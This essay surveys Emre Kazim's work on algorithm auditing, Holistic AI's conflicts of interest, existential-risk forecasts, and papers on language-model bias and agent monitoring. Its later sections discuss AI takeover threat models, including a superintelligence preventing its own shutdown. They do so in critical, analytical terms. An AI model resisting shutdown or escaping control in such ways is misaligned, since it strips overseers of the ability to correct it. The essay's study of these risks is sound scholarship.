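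None of these figures shows that a tool measures anything relevant to the job. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, want auditors to question the assumptions behind a hiring tool as well as whether it works as intended, because some of those assumptions are pseudo-scientific. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* does this for two commercial personality tools, Humantic AI and Crystal, by testing whether small changes in the input lead to only small changes in the output. A tool without this stability cannot be a valid test of personality, whatever its impact ratio.

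Koshiyama and colleagues are inconsistent about how much access a hiring audit needs. They place Local Law 144 at level 4, although in their scheme an auditor can compare selection rates at level 3. They also give recruitment as a typical use of level 3, whereas the 2021 hiring paper recommends high-level access because recruitment is high-risk. The hiring paper is more convincing, because at level 3 an auditor could calculate the 0.75 in the example but could not find out how many qualified women the tool had turned away.

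### Comments on British guidance

In February 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office consulted on its draft AI auditing framework. Kazim and Koshiyama responded with a workshop paper, *A Review of the UK-ICO's Draft Guidance on the AI Auditing Framework*. With Danielle Mendes Thame Denny, they developed it into a journal article, *AI auditing and impact assessment* (Kazim, Denny and Koshiyama, 2021). They welcomed the draft as a milestone towards common standards and liked that it covered both technical matters, such as assessing a system's impact, and organisational ones, such as human oversight.

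In December 2021, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, published a plan for a market in AI assurance, modelled partly on accounting and cybersecurity. In a second, more critical commentary, *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap*, Barrance, Kazim and colleagues (2022) doubted that these were good models. Both are mature industries with settled rules and a narrower scope, while AI changes so quickly that a standard may be out of date by the time a committee agrees on it.

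Barrance and colleagues also wrote that, because there were no recognised certificates, an assurance firm that vouched for an AI system provided "implicit accreditation" and in effect took on the risk if the system failed. They wanted a way to share that risk with the developer. They also expected companies to resist openness, and noted that the hiring firm HireVue published an explanation of its AI only after a campaign group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

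These doubts are in some tension with *Towards algorithm auditing*, in which several of the same people compare algorithm audits to financial ones. AI could need audits as much as company accounts do even if the same methods won't work for both. But the comparison is reassuring largely because accounting has settled standards, which Barrance and colleagues say AI lacks.

### The company's growth

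When Leavy interviewed Kazim, Holistic AI was a London start-up with Koshiyama as chief executive. Kazim and Koshiyama later became co-CEOs. In the 2021 hiring paper they described the company as an AI risk management start-up whose services included audits. It now presents its main product as an AI governance platform, software that large organisations use to manage their AI. It has since also researched language models and AI agents.

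Mozilla Ventures (2024), an investment fund started by the maker of the Firefox browser, announced an investment in Holistic AI on 18 March 2024 without giving the amount. The fund described the platform as covering trust, risk, security and compliance. Holistic AI says it has worked with organisations including Allegis, Mapfre, Michelin, Unilever, Wikimedia and Writer. Kazim was still listed as co-CEO in the Holistic AI co-founder's speaker biography for a September 2026 conference.

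The company is sometimes credited with $200 million raised in May 2024 by a different start-up, in Paris, which was then also called Holistic AI and soon renamed itself H. A Bloomberg report in The Star, *DeepMind alumni raise US$200mil funding round for Holistic AI*, names its chief executive as Charles Kantor and says his co-founders came from Google's DeepMind laboratory. The start-up was building AI models rather than auditing them. The round consisted of $80 million in shares and $120 million in convertible debt.

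Holistic AI's move from audits to a platform changes its role. An auditor judges a system on behalf of other people, while a governance platform helps the system's owner run it. A firm can sell both, but it has a stake in the result if it audits a customer who relies on its platform.

### Who pays the auditor

The people who predicted an audit industry were also building a business in it, and they have disclosed this. In the hiring paper, Kazim and Koshiyama declare that they are co-founders of Holistic AI and that the company offers audits. Barrance and colleagues declare that Holistic AI employed all six of them. *Towards algorithm auditing* lists Holistic AI among its authors' affiliations. It also lists Unilever, now one of the company's named customers, and Cisco, whose research centre gave Koshiyama and Treleaven a grant. Holistic AI's web page for the paper invites readers of the preprint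 to "Get a demo".

This interest doesn't make the arguments wrong, and anyone can check the seven levels or the bias measures, as in the examples above. It matters more for claims that are harder to check, such as the prediction of "exponential growth" in auditing or the view that audits make AI trustworthy. The 2024 paper is a survey and a framework, and it includes no test of whether audited systems do less harm than others.

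Weak audits can also do harm. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes how they can give a company credit it has not earned. Google, for example, once submitted a privacy assessment suggesting perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services in the same period. Even a tough audit may change little. Facebook commissioned a review of its civil rights record, and in 2020 the auditors published 89 pages of severe criticism. The company promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all, and nobody could force it to adopt them.

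*Outsider Oversight* (2022) draws on other kinds of audit, where companies have compromised auditors by choosing, paying or employing them. AI auditing has fewer safeguards than accounting. The DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, found that in most sectors anyone could enter the market without a check on their quality. It concluded that an audit without agreed standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice", a description that fits much of what the industry sells as assurance.

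Kazim and his co-authors accept much of this. Barrance and colleagues warn against companies auditing only what the public is likely to examine, and want accepted standards and regulation to prevent it. *The argument for holistic AI audits* calls for auditors without conflicts of interest. Koshiyama and colleagues add that a law should set the minimum level of access, so that people without the technical knowledge to choose it do not have to. These proposals would restrain bad auditors and bring more work to good ones, including Holistic AI.

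Standards and access do not settle who hires the auditor. New York's rules let the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor, but exclude anyone who helped develop or use the tool or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The law does not require an employer to change a tool because of the audit's findings. In *We're using AI more and more for hiring*, Engler (2021) examined early audits of hiring systems and the incentives behind them. He concluded that auditing alone would not produce accountability, and that a regulator would have to enforce specific standards for what counts as an audit.

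## Existential risk, language models and AI agents, 2024 to 2026

Kazim's papers on auditing deal with harms that an auditor can measure in a working system, such as a hiring tool's bias towards men. In 2024 he turned to existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) ask why people worry about this risk and how to reduce both the worry and the harm that contributes to it. Airlie Hilliard and Kazim worked at Holistic AI, and Stephan Ledain was at UCL. The article appeared online in November 2024 and then in the 2025 volume of *AI and Ethics*.

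### Why people fear AI

The article begins with two forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting short-term events, put it at 0.38%, and AI experts at 3%. Hilliard and colleagues conclude that the threat of AI "completely taking over" is low, and look for other reasons for the public's concern.

One reason is lack of knowledge, since less than a third of the public can confidently explain how AI works. Another is lack of exposure. Almost twice as many regular users of generative AI as non-users are optimistic about it. The news also covers lawsuits and failures more than successes, and films have shown menacing machines since *Metropolis* in 1927. (Their list of such films carelessly includes *Short Circuit* and *Bicentennial Man*, whose robots are sympathetic.) They also say that people distrust general-purpose systems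 more than tools with one job, partly because it is unclear what a general-purpose system will do and who would answer for its mistakes.

They treat misalignment as a real problem. They define the alignment problem as ensuring that AI systems keep benefiting people as they become more capable, and they accept that human values are hard to program. They write that misaligned AI is "the first step on the path to the doomsday scenario" in which humanity can no longer determine its future, though their examples are less dramatic cases of hiring and criminal justice systems that discriminate. Kazim did not go as far as this doomsday warning in 2021, when he and Hanna called computers tools whose purposes people set.

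### Where the forecasts come from

Both figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar and the institute report the median forecasts on AI. "Extinction" here means that AI wipes out humanity or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, and "catastrophe" means that it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

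| Event and forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Hilliard and colleagues don't mention the date or time horizon of the forecast. The forecasters made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and two years before the article came out. The question also left out any future in which people survive but lose control, which is the scenario the article calls doomsday. A low forecast of extinction therefore doesn't show that a takeover is unlikely.

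These numbers are also not obviously low. With about eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction amounts to 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% chance to about 30 million. The forecasters did not treat the risk as negligible. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, 100 new researchers or $50 billion among various risks. Hadshar reports that AI received the largest share every time except one, when superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk.

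The figures could also be too high. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader points out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction six orders of magnitude lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. An institute staff member replied that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this. According to the full report, quoted in another comment, about 42% of the experts, across all subjects, had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common among effective altruists. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

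### Does ignorance explain the fear?

Explaining why people hold a fear does not show that it is unfounded. Someone may fear flying because of disaster films, and the plane may still have a faulty engine. Hilliard and colleagues avoid the crudest form of this mistake, because they cite the forecasts before they turn to psychology. But the forecasts are then their main evidence that the danger is small. The psychology adds no evidence for that, and it could explain complacency just as well. A person who uses a chatbot every day without trouble learns that this chatbot is mostly harmless, which is weak evidence about a far more capable system.

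The forecasts also fit badly with the explanation that fear of AI comes mainly from ignorance. The AI experts presumably knew more about AI than the superforecasters, yet they put the risk about eight times higher. Hilliard and colleagues could reply that people who already worry about AI are more likely to become experts on its risks, and the meetup figures give this some support. But a similar doubt applies to their own evidence on exposure, since people who like AI are more likely to use it.

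They also blame "mass hysteria" for the nearly 34,000 signatures on a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who knows AI well and whose book they cite on the alignment problem.

A survey from UCL gives their view better support. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports what AI researchers in more than 90 countries said worried them most about AI. Of 3,718 responses, 3.4% mentioned existential risk, 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, and 10.6% mentioned malicious use. So most people in the field are not preoccupied with extinction. But the survey didn't ask how likely they thought extinction was, and a researcher who puts the chance at 5% may still worry more about the misuse of AI today.

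### Were AI's capabilities exaggerated?

Hilliard and colleagues think exaggerated accounts of what AI can do add to the fear. Their example of self-driving cars is fair, since the prediction that these would be universally available by 2020 was badly wrong. They also say news outlets exaggerated how close AI had come to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like abilities across many tasks.

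That complaint looks weaker now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's short-term forecasts with events. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The forecast presented in the article as most reassuring came from people who had greatly underestimated AI progress, and by late 2026 AI had advanced much further.

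This does not prove that their extinction forecast was too low, because the institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and views on long-term risk. But in a follow-up survey described by Hadshar, superforecasters raised their median estimate of the risk from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. By that reasoning, anyone who now thinks AGI by 2070 is more likely than they did in 2022 should also put the risk higher.

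The article's evidence on jobs has a similar problem with dates. Hilliard and colleagues observe that the share of companies using AI rose from 31% to 35% between 2021 and 2022 while global unemployment fell. Economies were recovering from the pandemic at the time, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that period.

### Education, regulation and human frailty

Hilliard and colleagues ask developers and the companies that use AI to explain their systems, govern themselves ethically and monitor each system for as long as it runs. They want policymakers to learn more about the technology and to pass and enforce laws specific to AI, and they want judges to hold those who break these laws to account. They say users should follow instructions, respect a system's limits, educate themselves and look for balanced coverage. They also want academics to study whether self-governance and laws increase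 trust.

These are sensible measures against bias and careless use, but their connection to extinction is looser. The section that proposes them is titled "How can (the perception of) existential risk be reduced?", which combines reducing the risk with reducing the perception of it. These are different aims, because a company could win trust for a dangerous system with a good explanation, or frighten people by honestly reporting a fault that it then fixes. Apart from a general call to mitigate risks, the proposals do not address dangers specific to very capable AI, such as a system that resists being shut down.

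The article presents HireVue's explanation of its hiring software as a sign that companies are already becoming more open, but in 2022 Kazim and Barrance had used the same document as an example of a company opening up only under pressure. The authors declare no conflict of interest, although two of them worked for Holistic AI and the article recommends AI governance. In 2021, Kazim had declared his stake in the company.

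A more direct way to argue against existential risk is to dispute the reasons for believing in it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out three such arguments and find them all unconvincing. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.) None attributes fear of AI to ignorance, but one comes close to the article's recommendations. According to this argument, AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness or poor foresight, and since there are good reasons to correct these failings anyway, researchers need not devote many resources to scenarios of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

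Swoboda and colleagues answer that people may have to study those scenarios to find out which failings matter. Separate research groups might each act reasonably and still create a danger together. A defender can call this a failure of coordination, and so another human failing, but if every technological disaster counts as human failing, the argument no longer offers guidance on what to do. Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity may get only one chance with a superintelligent system. This is a fair challenge to a programme built on education and transparency, which relies heavily on learning from mistakes.

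Another argument holds that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI, for instance by not building it or by switching it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that developers would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop, and they point out that no leading laboratory joined the proposed pause. Their claim that a superintelligence could prevent a shutdown is less well supported, because they infer it largely from the definition of superintelligence, and greater intelligence doesn't by itself supply electricity or computer chips.

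The remaining argument is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this, since politicians in California and Washington acted on deepfakes and bias during the debate about extinction. All these replies remove reasons for dismissing the risk but do not show how large it is.

### Measuring bias in language models

From 2024 Kazim also co-authored technical papers on language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. He often wrote with Zekun Wu, who has held posts at UCL and Holistic AI. Each of the four papers described here has between five and ten authors, and Kazim is never listed first, so it would be wrong to credit him with the engineering.

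*SAGED* (Guan, Demchak and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline that tests models for bias in five stages. It collects texts about different groups, turns them into prompts, gathers a model's responses, scores these for qualities such as sentiment, and compares the scores between groups. One of the measures is the impact ratio used in New York's bias audits. Because a gloomy text about a country tends to draw a gloomy response, the pipeline can also put another country's name into the same text and compare the responses.

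The authors tested it on four fairly small models, with the G20 countries as the groups. All four were notably negative about Russia, and three were also notably negative about China. The bias shifted when the models played US presidents. A gap in sentiment is not necessarily bias, though, because a model may describe a country at war negatively for good reason.

In *HEARTS*, King, Wu and colleagues (2025) study stereotypes, which they define as generalised claims about social groups. They assembled 57,201 English sentences about gender, profession, nationality, race, religion and LGBTQ+ topics by expanding a dataset from *Towards Auditing Large Language Models* (Wu, Bulathwela and Koshiyama, 2023), which Kazim did not co-author. They then trained a small model, ALBERT-v2, to decide whether a sentence contains a stereotype.

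They measure success by the macro-F1 score. For each of the two answers, "stereotype" and "no stereotype", the F1 score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of sentences given that answer for which it is correct, and R is the share of sentences deserving that answer that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The trained model reached 81.5%, against 68% for the best large language models, and matched a larger model called BERT while causing 200 times less carbon dioxide. The authors also added a measure of confidence in the model's explanations, but its correlation with correct answers was only 0.18, so it is a poor guide to when the model is wrong.

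King and colleagues used the detector to check 16 language models for stereotypes, giving each model 1,050 neutral prompts. The rate of stereotypes fell by 23% from one generation of models to the next. Meta's LLaMA models produced the most, followed by Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude.

The detector's own mistakes affect such comparisons. Suppose it catches 80% of stereotypes and wrongly flags 20% of harmless sentences, which would give a macro-F1 of 80% on a balanced test. If a model's true rate fell from 20% to 10%, the detector would report

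- before: 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 32%
- after: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26%.

The reported rate has fallen by less than a fifth even though the true rate has halved. The real improvement between generations may therefore be larger than 23%. The ranking also depends on the assumption that the detector makes similar mistakes on every model's style of writing.

### Software libraries and AI agents

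An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction. In *LibVulnWatch*, Wu, Cho and colleagues (2025) use agents to inspect open-source AI libraries, the free, shared code that developers use to build AI systems. The agents collect evidence from the code, its documentation and databases of known weaknesses. They score each library on its licence, security, maintenance, dependence on other software and compliance with regulation. Holistic AI publishes the results on its *LibVulnWatch* leaderboard.

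In a trial on 20 libraries, the system covered up to 88% of the checks in the OpenSSF Scorecard, an established security tool, and reported up to 19 further risks per library. Both figures are maximums, so they don't describe a typical library, and the further risks are an improvement only if they are real. Using open-source code solves one problem from Kazim's work on auditing, because anyone can read the code, so outsiders have access that a company would normally reserve for its own staff.

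Wu, Cho, Kazim and six others presented AgentGraph at the AAAI conference in 2026, in a paper that dblp lists at three pages. The tool converts an AI agent's trace, the record of its steps, into a graph that people can explore and use to test how robust the system is. Unlike a log that lists events in order of time, the graph can show which result fed into which later step, so a reviewer can trace a wrong answer back to its source. This is a practical form of the monitoring Kazim called for in 2024, though it depends on a complete record and on someone acting on the findings.

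### Advisory roles and publications

Holistic AI describes Kazim as an active member of the AI Safety Institute at NIST, the US standards agency, and as a member of the OECD's Network of Experts on AI. At the US institute, "member" may refer to a consortium it ran that companies and universities could join. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The OECD has published several of Kazim's articles on its website.

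London Tech Week's *Dr Emre Kazim* also describes him as "an expert on" the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. This could mean that he sat on the body or that he took part in its consultations. Holistic AI's biography does not mention the role. These are speaker and company profiles, so they are weaker evidence than an appointment notice from the organisations themselves.

In June 2026, dblp listed 18 journal articles, excluding two corrections, and seven conference papers, about half the company's figure of more than 50 peer-reviewed articles. But dblp covers mainly computer science and is incomplete even there. It omits the 2021 paper on auditing recruitment software and the 2024 version of *Towards algorithm auditing*. The true number is therefore above 25, and the company's figure may be right.
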